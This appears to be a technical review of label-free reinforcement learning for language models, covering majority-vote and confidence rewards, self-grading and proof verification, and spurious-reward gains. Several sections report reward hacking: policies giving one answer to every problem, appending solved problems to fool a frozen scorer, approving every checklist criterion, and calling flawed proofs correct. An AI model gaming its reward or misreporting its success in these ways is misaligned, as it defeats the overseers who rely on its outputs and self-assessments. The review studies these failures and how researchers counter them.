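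Genius trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 general requests without labels, and the model's average on seven reasoning tests rose from 49.65% to 57.08%. Its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same or improved slightly. Genius has better support than Intuitor for its "Yes" under open-ended tasks because it did train on general requests, but the clear gains were on questions with definite answers.

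### The sharpening argument

He et al. argue that all these rewards sharpen the policy's existing preferences. They derive this effect for voting.

For a fixed reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The voting reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the probability, its new share is

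$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

With $\beta=1$, a share of 0.40 becomes $1.087/(1.087+0.60)$, or 0.64. The next round raises it to 0.83. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the majority answer is wrong, a right answer that starts with a share of 0.30 falls to 0.18 and then to 0.08.

These figures are the optimum for each round, and a single real update moves only part of the way there. But $\beta=1$ is a far stronger penalty than usual. Zhao and colleagues used 0.005, which would take the optimum from 0.40 to almost exactly 1 in one round.

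The theorem extends this to many rounds under two assumptions:

- The majority answer to each problem never changes, which He and colleagues expect when the number of samples is large enough.
- Every update increases the majority answer's share.

The policy then converges to giving only its initial majority answer. The paper gives a convergence rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$. This rate describes ideal updates better than real ones, because the second assumption is only that the share rises, not that it rises at a particular speed.

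The first assumption can't have held in the AMC run. The policy ended 20 points above the starting policy's voting accuracy, which would have been impossible if no vote had changed. Many votes must have changed from wrong to right, presumably because practice on some problems helped with others. The theorem treats each problem separately, so it leaves out this effect. It describes what voting does to an answer once the vote has settled, but it doesn't set a limit on what the policy can learn before then.

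### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, training with a voting reward matched or beat training with true answers on three test sets. Later, test scores fell while the voting reward kept rising.

They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, for five different rewards. Nearly all the runs eventually declined. Even with the most stable settings combined, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The rewards failed in three ways:

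| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Repetition |
| Average entropy | Repetition |

The formulas explain the last three rows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.00003, so the policy can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this advantage, but the policy can then raise its reward by adding predictable text. The average log-probability of the 100-token answer is −0.105, and adding 100 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.999, raises it to −0.053.

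A policy trained on votes has a different shortcut. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such a policy eventually gave the same final answer to every problem in a batch, and even across batches. All its answers then agree, so it gets the full reward regardless of the question.

Papers disagree about how well self-certainty holds up as a reward. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking when the policy being trained also computed the score. When a frozen copy of the starting model did the scoring, the policy learned by about step 100 to append an already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. But Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *JURY-RL* that training with self-certainty on the same 7,500 problems collapsed after an initial gain, even though the policy did its own scoring. Ye and colleagues saw training with self-certainty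 end in confident repetition over ten passes through the data. Updating the scorer along with the policy seems to prevent one kind of reward hacking, but it doesn't make the reward safe for long runs.

### One problem at a time

To test whether the early gains come from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 problems separately, 100 times each, using the average log-probability as the reward instead of a vote. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

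Training on one problem could still help with another. In a further experiment, the model was trained separately on each of six problems where the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. Each time, two other problems went from wrong to right. The same two had done so in the first experiment, so the model was already close to solving them. The result shows that sharpening can carry over between problems, but not how often it does.

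The number of problems also matters. With the voting reward, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. The outcomes for 32 and 512 problems were each the same across three random seeds. He and colleagues suggest that a policy can memorize a few answers without changing its general behavior. In their runs, the policy moved half as far from its starting version with 32 problems as with 512.

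This makes voting safest when it is used as Zuo and colleagues used it, to adapt a model to a small test set such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. MATH-500 is close in size to the set of 512 on which training collapsed, but the policy went through MATH-500 only 10 times, compared with more than 37 times for the other set.

In an extreme test, He and colleagues trained a policy on the majority answers to 32 problems, chosen because those answers were almost always wrong. The policy learned the wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC improved. The labels can't have taught it the right mathematics, so a gain after training on majority votes doesn't prove that the votes were informative.

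### Checking the vote

If the sharpening argument holds, a lasting solution needs information from outside the policy. JURY-RL gets it from Lean, a proof checker. As before, the policy writes eight answers and a vote picks the majority answer, but that answer earns a reward only if the system can prove it correct. The system tests only the majority answer, so each group needs just one check.

If the proof search finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the search may have failed. Scoring every answer 0 would give the policy nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback, ResZero, which sets the majority answer aside and favors the more popular of the remaining answers.

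Suppose the eight answers are 7, 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 3 and 5, and the system can't prove that 7 is right. With the paper's settings, each 12 gets a reward of 0.086, the 3 and the 5 get −0.081, and each 7 gets −0.0025. After GRPO's normalization, these become advantages of about +1.46, −1.37 and −0.04. The fallback mainly rewards the second most popular answer, which nobody has checked, and barely affects the majority, although Chen and colleagues describe it as penalizing the majority. If 7 is right, the policy moves toward a wrong answer.

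The results are good nonetheless. These are averages over nine benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check, 0 if unproven | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof check, vote if unproven | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

The result in the fourth row is odd. Giving the majority answer a reward of 1 whether or not the system proves it is identical to a plain vote, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 7 points lower than with plain voting. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to rewarding unproven answers, but a plain vote does that too. The difference must come from something else, such as random variation between runs or how far each policy had collapsed when it was tested. Ye and colleagues, who list the same scores for plain voting, say they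 report the best checkpoint for methods that collapse late. Comparisons with voting therefore depend heavily on when training stops.

The check can also be wrong, because the system has to translate each question and answer into a formal statement before it can look for a proof, and it sometimes mistranslates them. Of the answers the check accepted, 15.5% were wrong, compared with 24.1% for a language-model judge, but it failed to confirm 12% of right answers, compared with 3.9% for the judge. JURY-RL needs no answer key, but it needs a task that software can translate into formal mathematics. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also checks the vote with an outside tool, to stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes in each round.

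### Buying labels or asking another model

Correct answers to some of the problems are another source of outside information, and it matters which problems get them. Suppose the vote is wrong on 40% of problems and the trainer can get correct answers for 20% of all problems. Choosing those problems at random would leave 32% of all problems with a wrong label, compared with 20% if the trainer chose only problems where the vote is wrong. But the trainer doesn't know which votes are wrong. A close vote is a reasonable warning sign, but it misses the problems on which the policy consistently makes the same mistake, where voting does the most harm.

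A second model's entropy can also serve as the reward, so that the policy gets a higher reward for answers on which that model has lower entropy. This adds any information the second model has and the policy lacks. But the reward still measures confidence, not correctness, and if the second model stays fixed, the policy can learn to exploit it like any other fixed judge.

### Changing how the policy learns from the vote

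Other methods still use the vote as their only source of information but try to limit the harm it causes. Ye and colleagues' method, OM-GRPO, calculates the reward from the final answers but doesn't update the policy on the final answer's tokens. The policy then has to change the reasoning that leads to the answer to raise its reward, because it can't directly make one answer more likely whatever the question.

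The reward is also softer than a plain vote, because each answer is rewarded by the share of the group that agrees with it. To estimate this share better, the policy reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer after each pair, which counts as an extra vote. This worked better than writing more full solutions. Without the pairs, voting with 64 solutions did no better than voting with 8 or 16 (average scores of 34.4, 34.4 and 34.7). More votes give a more precise measure of which answer the policy prefers, but they can't correct that preference when it is wrong.

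OM-GRPO averaged 35.19, 31.21 and 43.25 on the three models in the table above, slightly below JURY-RL each time. When Ye and colleagues removed the mask, the collapse returned. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse.

They also compared OM-GRPO with voting when the policy trains on the test questions. The paper reports one average for each method, which for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 36.92 before training to 35.09 with voting. That figure combines two measures, and separating them gives a clearer picture:

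| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average accuracy of one answer | At least one of 4 to 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6% | 46.3% |
| Vote | 33.2% | 37.0% |
| OM-GRPO | 34.2% | 44.0% |

Voting made single answers more accurate but reduced the number of problems the policy could solve given several attempts. Sharpening would have this effect, because the policy stops writing the less common answers, including correct ones. OM-GRPO kept most of the variety in answers.

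It's less clear whether OM-GRPO prevents collapse or only delays it. It remained stable for ten passes through 7,500 problems, or 75,000 prompts. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 68,000, so OM-GRPO has lasted only slightly longer. And because it adds no outside information, the policy's reasoning still moves toward whichever answer is popular.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces TTRL-Guard, a method meant to detect when a vote is going wrong and intervene on individual problems. It tracks the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leading answer has changed recently. These signals need no labels, but they can't show whether a stable vote is for a right or wrong answer.

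*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards every answer except the most common one, even though the right answer is sometimes in the minority. Keeping the full distribution of answers preserves the right one, but the method still needs a way to identify it.

### What the policy already knows

Voting helps most where the policy is already close to the right answer. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level, but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. The starting scores were similar, so the difference probably reflects how many problems the model could already solve, but not reliably.

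How long training lasts before it collapses also depends on the model. In He and colleagues' runs, almost none of the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B were right by step 200. For a model of the same size that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, more than 80% of the rewards stayed right throughout. He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training with true answers. Across seven models, the collapse step was closely related to that gain, and finding it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They also claim that the test needs no true answers, but it does require an answer key, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones.

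Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. EMPO, another method in He and colleagues' survey, relaxes this requirement by grouping answers with similar meanings, but it needs a reliable way to tell when two answers mean the same thing. Grouping may work for one-sentence explanations, but 64 essays on the same topic would probably all differ, so each would get one vote.

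## Can a model grade its own work during training?

Rewards based on voting or confidence don't require the policy to judge whether an answer is right. A training program can get that judgment by prompting the policy again with its own answer and a request for a verdict. Papers call this self-verification, but they use the term for three different arrangements.

- In self-grading, the policy's verdict on its own answer becomes the reward for that answer.
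- In verification training, the policy judges answers whose correctness the trainer already knows, and earns a reward when its verdict matches the known label.
- In checking by computation, a program tests the answer with a procedure that takes much less work than finding it, such as running code or working out a sum.

Only self-grading lets the policy raise its reward by changing its opinion of the same answer.

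### How lenient marking raises the reward

Soft-SVeRL is a self-grading method in which the policy marks its answers against a checklist. Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives its own answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training tries to raise the average score, and the gradient of that average has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]=E\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+E\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

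The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the second raises the scores of answers the policy already writes. With a fixed judge, the second term is zero because the policy's weights don't affect the score. Dash and colleagues point out that when the policy is the judge, better answers and more lenient grading both raise the objective, and nothing in the objective favors better answers over lenient grading.

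Suppose the policy's answers to the prompt about Paris usually have four bullet points instead of three. It can increase its reward by learning to write three, or by learning to answer "yes" when asked whether there are exactly three. Saying "yes" is probably easier to learn, because the same answer works for every criterion of every prompt. Some software updates the policy only on the tokens of its answers, which leaves out the second term. The verdicts can still drift, because the same weights produce them.

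The policy also tends to make the same mistakes when judging answers as when writing them. A model that miscounts sentences while writing will probably miscount them while checking. Dash and colleagues therefore argue that a judge's accuracy on a separate test set matters less than its accuracy on the answers the policy currently writes.

When one policy was trained on its own grades with no safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The paper calls this failure always-yes collapse because the model ends up approving almost every criterion, whether or not the answer meets it.

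The 19-point fall may come from updates made just before every answer gets full marks. Uniform full marks can't explain it, because GRPO would have no differences to learn from and the policy would stop improving rather than get worse. But if seven of eight answers get full marks and one gets a stray "no", GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, so a nearly random verdict causes a large update. These runs also had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

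Freezing the judge prevents the drift but doesn't improve the judge. With a frozen copy of the starting policy as judge, the score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. The two runs had different lengths, but they suggest that the policy without a frozen judge got worse because training changed its judgment.

### What Soft-SVeRL adds

Soft-SVeRL asks the policy for several verdicts on each criterion and counts the criterion as met if at least 75% of them are "yes". With three votes, all three must be "yes", and with eight, at least six must be. Repeated voting reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. If the policy has a 50% chance of approving an unmet criterion on each vote, the eight-vote rule counts it as met only 14% of the time. If that chance is 95%, the rule counts it as met 99% of the time.

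The second remedy is to have the policy practice judging. Some practice examples come with gold verdicts. Others are replayed from the current run and labeled by the policy's own votes. A criterion is labeled as met if at least 75% of the votes approve it and as not met if at most 37.5% do, and the software discards the rest. Replay trains the judge on the kind of answers it has to score, but it can also turn a consistent mistake into a training label.

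The third remedy is a penalty that applies when an answer fails at least one criterion. It lowers the probability of "yes" on every criterion that got at least one "yes" vote. Suppose an answer gets eight, eight and three "yes" votes out of eight on its three criteria. It fails the third, so the penalty as written discourages approval of all three, including the two the answer probably meets. This may be why a strong penalty worked less well than a weak one.

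The penalty also applies only when the policy itself judges that an answer has failed. If the policy approved every answer, the penalty would disappear when it was most needed, and only the gold examples would still discourage leniency.

| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Gold examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Gold examples, three votes, weak penalty | 75.56% |
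| Replayed examples added | 76.27% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02% |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so if the score is the share of prompts answered correctly, each improvement after the first version amounts to about four prompts, too few to show that any one change helped. The total gain of about 17 prompts is more convincing, but every version includes both the gold examples and the penalty, so the results can't show which of them prevents collapse. They also can't show that the protection lasts, because these runs stopped at step 100 and the unprotected score of 55.1% comes from step 400.

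Policies trained with outside judges reached 84% to 85%, but this is only a loose comparison because those runs lasted 500 steps. The gap was already clear by step 200, however. Self-grading saves the memory an outside judge would need, but it may not save computation, because a policy that votes eight times on each criterion gives eight times as many verdicts as an outside judge that votes once.

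### Human preferences as an anchor

Self-grading is older than these checklist methods. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024 (described in *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In each round, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains to prefer the ones it scored higher. Wu and colleagues found that the model's judgment could fall behind its writing and stall progress, so they added a "meta-judge" role in which the model also evaluates its own evaluations.

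Lu and colleagues argue that a model can't become a reliable judge from its own output alone, so they add human preferences. Their method, URPO, trains one model with GRPO on three kinds of data:

- For mathematics and programming problems with known answers, a rule-based checker gives the reward.
- For preference data, the model scores several existing answers to a prompt, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the known one.
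- For open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers, scores all eight in one go, and uses those scores as the rewards.

The reward for ranking is Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the known order is A, B, C and the model scores them 9, 6 and 7, it has two pairs right and one wrong, so the reward is 1/3. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on the checkable problems and the preferences. After that, it starts to grade its own answers to open-ended requests.

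Scoring the answers together may protect URPO from uniform leniency. If the model adds two points to all eight scores, GRPO subtracts the higher average and the advantages stay the same. The model can still score the wrong answers higher, for example those that follow its usual patterns.

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO guided by a separate reward model, which was trained on preferences in the same ranking format. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.66 on six mathematics tests. GRPO with the separate reward model scored 42.24 on AlpacaEval and averaged 32.66 on the mathematics tests.

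The effect of self-grading is clearer when parts of URPO's training data are left out. Without open-ended requests, and therefore without self-grading, the AlpacaEval score fell from the base model's 41.61 to 31.43. So the self-graded requests made a large difference to general answers, although the score with them was only about three points above the base model's. They made little difference in mathematics, where the version trained without them averaged 35.03. Most of URPO's advantage over the separate reward model in mathematics must come from something else, perhaps practice at ranking answers.

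The model needed preference data to become a good judge. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers, the base model scored 57.2. Training raised the score to 62.4 without preference data and to about 85 with it. The paper doesn't report how well the model trained without preference data answered general requests, so the harm from its poor judgment is unknown.

Lu and colleagues also cite a RewardBench score of 85.15, against 83.55 for the separate reward model, as evidence that writing and judging improve each other. That score comes from the version trained without open-ended requests, which never graded its own answers to them. It shows that mathematics and programming problems can help a model learn to judge, but it isn't evidence that self-grading does.

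### Learning to judge known answers

If practice at ranking improved URPO's results in mathematics, training a model only to judge might also make it better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026).

In each round, the policy answers a batch of mathematics problems, and a rule-based checker labels each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The software drops problems on which every attempt was wrong, then selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The policy sees each problem with one of these answers and judges whether the answer is correct. Its reward depends only on whether its verdict matches the label, so it gets no reward for the answers it wrote.

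Always outputting "yes" is a poor strategy here because it is correct for only half the batch. A GRPO group contains several verdicts on the same answer, so approving a wrong answer gets a negative advantage whenever another verdict in the group rejects it.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 steps, and average answer length. The last column is for a policy that alternated between training to solve and training to judge.

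| Policy size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) | 40.3% |

Models trained only to judge answers did about as well on average as models trained to solve problems, and their answers were much shorter. But on AIME 2025, one of the hardest tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after training to judge and 18.1% after training to solve.

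The table has no scores from before training, so it doesn't show how much training to solve helped. If it helped little, doing "about as well" means less. Chen and colleagues report some starting scores from a separate test, in which the smallest model answered each problem many times and the majority answer counted. On MATH-500, this model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge, so training to judge matched a gain of only two points.

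Learning to judge answers probably helps a model solve problems because it often has to work through a problem to decide whether an answer is right, and so practises solving. Chen and colleagues instead emphasize that the model learns to notice errors in its own reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue from them. The model trained to judge recovered more often than the one trained to solve, which barely improved on the untrained model.

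They also claim that the transfer works in only one direction, because models trained to solve didn't become better judges. Their results support this only for the two smaller models. When judging another model's solutions, the smallest model went from 45.6% to 46.0% after training to solve, compared with 62.3% after training to judge. The 3-billion-parameter model became a worse judge after training to solve. But the largest model rose from 64.5% to 68.8% after training to solve, close to the 69.5% it reached after training to judge.

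This method doesn't reduce the supervision needed. It uses the same reference answers as ordinary RLVR, but to label verdicts instead of to reward solutions. Soft-SVeRL also trains on gold verdicts, so some of its three-point gain could come from that training and not from self-grading. Dash and colleagues didn't run a version with the gold verdicts alone.

### Verifying proofs without an answer key

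Chen and colleagues could label verdicts automatically because each problem had a short answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) used labels from mathematicians to train a verifier for written proofs, which have no short answer.

An earlier model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier writes an analysis and a score $s'$, and earns a reward of $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score.

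Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof a score of 0 gets full marks even if the error it describes doesn't exist. The experts therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. The meta-verifier itself measured that improvement, so part of it could reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

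The policy that writes the proofs then trains on the verifier's scores. Shao and colleagues found that without further training, the policy tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They therefore had the policy add an evaluation of its own work to each proof, and rewarded both parts. If $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures the honesty and quality of the self-evaluation, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

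$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z$$

$R_Z$ is the meta-verifier's score for the self-evaluation multiplied by one minus the gap between the policy's score and the verifier's. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
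| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In DeepSeekMath-V2, a false claim of success always lowers the policy's reward. When all its proofs of a problem fail, the attempts in which it admits the failure still get a positive advantage, so the policy learns to recognize errors that it can't yet fix. The policy's assessment of its own proof never sets the reward for that proof, and in this respect the method works like one with a fixed judge. But the policy starts each round as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier starts from a model that can both prove and verify.

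As the policy improved, its errors became harder for people to find, and Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labeling. The verifier writes many analyses of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the data set.

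If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw and the analyses are independent, at least one of 64 will find it 99.9% of the time. More analyses also produce more imaginary flaws, which is why the meta-verifier has to check them. But if the verifier can't recognize a certain kind of error, running it 64 times won't help. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but don't give a rate.

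The best evidence for the finished model comes from competitions that experts graded. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation after training. The model started each problem with a pool of 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results show that its judgment was good enough to guide a long search, but we can't tell how much self-evaluation improved training because the paper has no comparable model trained without it.

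### When a sum can settle the question

Experts were necessary because nobody has a quick, reliable way to check a written proof. Answers to many other tasks can be checked quickly and reliably. He and colleagues give the example of LADDER, which trains a model on indefinite integrals. Finding a formula for the integral can be hard, but software can check a proposed formula by evaluating it numerically at a few points. Absolute Zero, another of their examples, gets its rewards by running programs.

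In their own experiment, He and colleagues use Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined with arithmetic to reach a target. For the numbers 25, 8, 7 and 3 and the target 60, one solution is 25 × 3 − 8 − 7. Four different numbers and four operations can be arranged into 7,680 expressions that use each number once, though many are equivalent. Checking an expression only requires doing three operations and confirming that it uses the right numbers.

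Because the policy did this check itself, the experiment tests self-grading. He and colleagues trained two base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. Both models were more accurate on new puzzles than when trained with a confidence reward, which is the average log-probability of the answer. The share of correct verdicts stayed above one half after a temporary dip, and the true solution rate kept rising. He and colleagues conclude that self-verification improved the policy without the collapse they saw with confidence rewards.

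The rising solution rate is good evidence for this. The share of correct verdicts is weaker evidence, because a policy that solves 60% of the puzzles and approves every answer would also give correct verdicts 60% of the time. The share of wrong answers the policy approved would be needed to rule out lenient marking.

The result also depended on the model and the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its score rose from above 60% to more than 80%. Even before this training, it scored higher than the base model did afterward. An easy check is therefore useful for self-grading only if the policy can carry it out reliably.

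### When is judging easier than producing?

All these methods rely on a generation-verification gap, meaning that a model can recognize a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. One way to measure the gap is to keep only the answers the model approves and see how many more of them are right. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$ and its verdicts have the error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$, the share of approved answers that are right is

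$$\frac{p\,(1-\rho^-)}{p\,(1-\rho^-)+(1-p)\,\rho^+}$$

If the policy is right 30% of the time and both error rates are 20%, then 63% of the approved answers are right, a gap of 33 percentage points over the policy's overall accuracy. The gap is positive whenever $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ is positive and the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If the model collapses to approving everything, $\rho^+$ is 1, $J$ is 0 and the gap that self-grading needs disappears.

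Whether checking an answer is usefully easier than producing one depends on the model as well as the task. The usual argument for a gap is that finding a solution can mean searching through a huge number of candidates, while checking one takes a few steps. But a language model may not carry out those steps correctly, even when a program can. The constraints in IFEval are very easy to check by code, yet the policy learned nothing from the untrained policy's verdicts on them. In mathematics, however, Aggarwal and colleagues raised a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's average by 3.6 points using a frozen copy of the policy as its judge.

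Shao and colleagues think models were at first no better at judging written proofs than at writing them, because models trained on final answers often approved proofs with obvious flaws. They used expert labels to make judging better than writing, and kept it better by spending more computation on judging as the proofs improved. Without such effort, judging may lose this advantage as training succeeds. Wu and colleagues' observation that judgment can lag behind writing is consistent with this, as are Chen and colleagues' results for their two smaller models.

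Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, argue that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more open it is to correlated errors and exploitation. The experiments here fit that view. Soft-SVeRL had gold verdicts, URPO had human preferences, Chen and colleagues had reference answers and Shao and colleagues had expert scores. Only the Countdown policy improved using its own verdicts without any labels, and in Countdown the rules of arithmetic determine the right verdict.

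Open-ended writing has no comparable rule. People can often tell that a story is dull without being able to write a better one, so a gap between judging and writing may exist there too. But URPO, the only one of these methods trained on general requests, learned what people prefer from people. Gupta and Joshi's advice to measure an assessor's errors at the start and end of training also applies here, but people would have to mark a new sample of answers each time because there is no program to supply the right verdicts.

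## How much of a reported gain comes from the supervision?

Training can raise a policy's benchmark score even if the reward has nothing to do with which answers are right. The policy may learn to put its final answer where the grader looks for it, use its best method more often, or become more likely to repeat answers it saw before reinforcement learning began. Researchers usually judge a source of reward by how much the score rises, but comparing scores before and after training can't separate these effects from what the policy learned from the supervision. A second run with a reward that carries no information gives some idea of how large these effects are.

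### Training on coin flips

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on one set of math problems, using several different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Which answers get a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Those that match the answer key | +29.1 points |
| Vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
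| Wrong labels | Those that match a popular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A random half | +21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything in the final-answer box | +13.8 |

The model improved even when a coin flip decided whether each answer got a reward. The theory of random checker errors predicts no learning in this case, because a coin flip has a $J$ of 0. The model also improved when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, and stayed the same only when every answer got a reward of 0.

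Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random, format and wrong-label rewards. The gains also varied by benchmark. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and true answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is less than one and a half problems.

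### Clipping and old habits

The average advantage under random rewards is zero, so the updates shouldn't favor any kind of answer. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping makes them favor some answers anyway. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% from its old value, positive advantages stop raising it, but negative ones still lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only positive advantages still change it. Clipping therefore pulls the probability back toward its old value.

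A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper clipping limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only raise its probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Over many updates, this difference favors whatever the model already tends to write.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half the gain from training.

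Prompting alone can also strengthen the model's habit of writing code. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which never wrote code on its own, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards. When they prevented clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain. However, two of their three ways of preventing it also cut the number of updates to an eighth. When they removed clipping from the formula directly, the results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs improved a lot. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in ability.

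### Problems the model has seen before

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems were in a model's training text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any.

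In one example, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the right answer, 7.

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the problems, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by making the model recall memorized answers. Wu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps each. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards or wrong labels, any gains were small and unstable. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones made performance collapse.

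Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment is consistent with that conclusion, but it changed more than contamination. Long sums are a different kind of task from competition problems, and a habit such as writing code may help less with them. The rewards also differed, because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers while the random reward was always 0 or 1. Partial credit was used because the answers have so many decimals that an exact match is rare.

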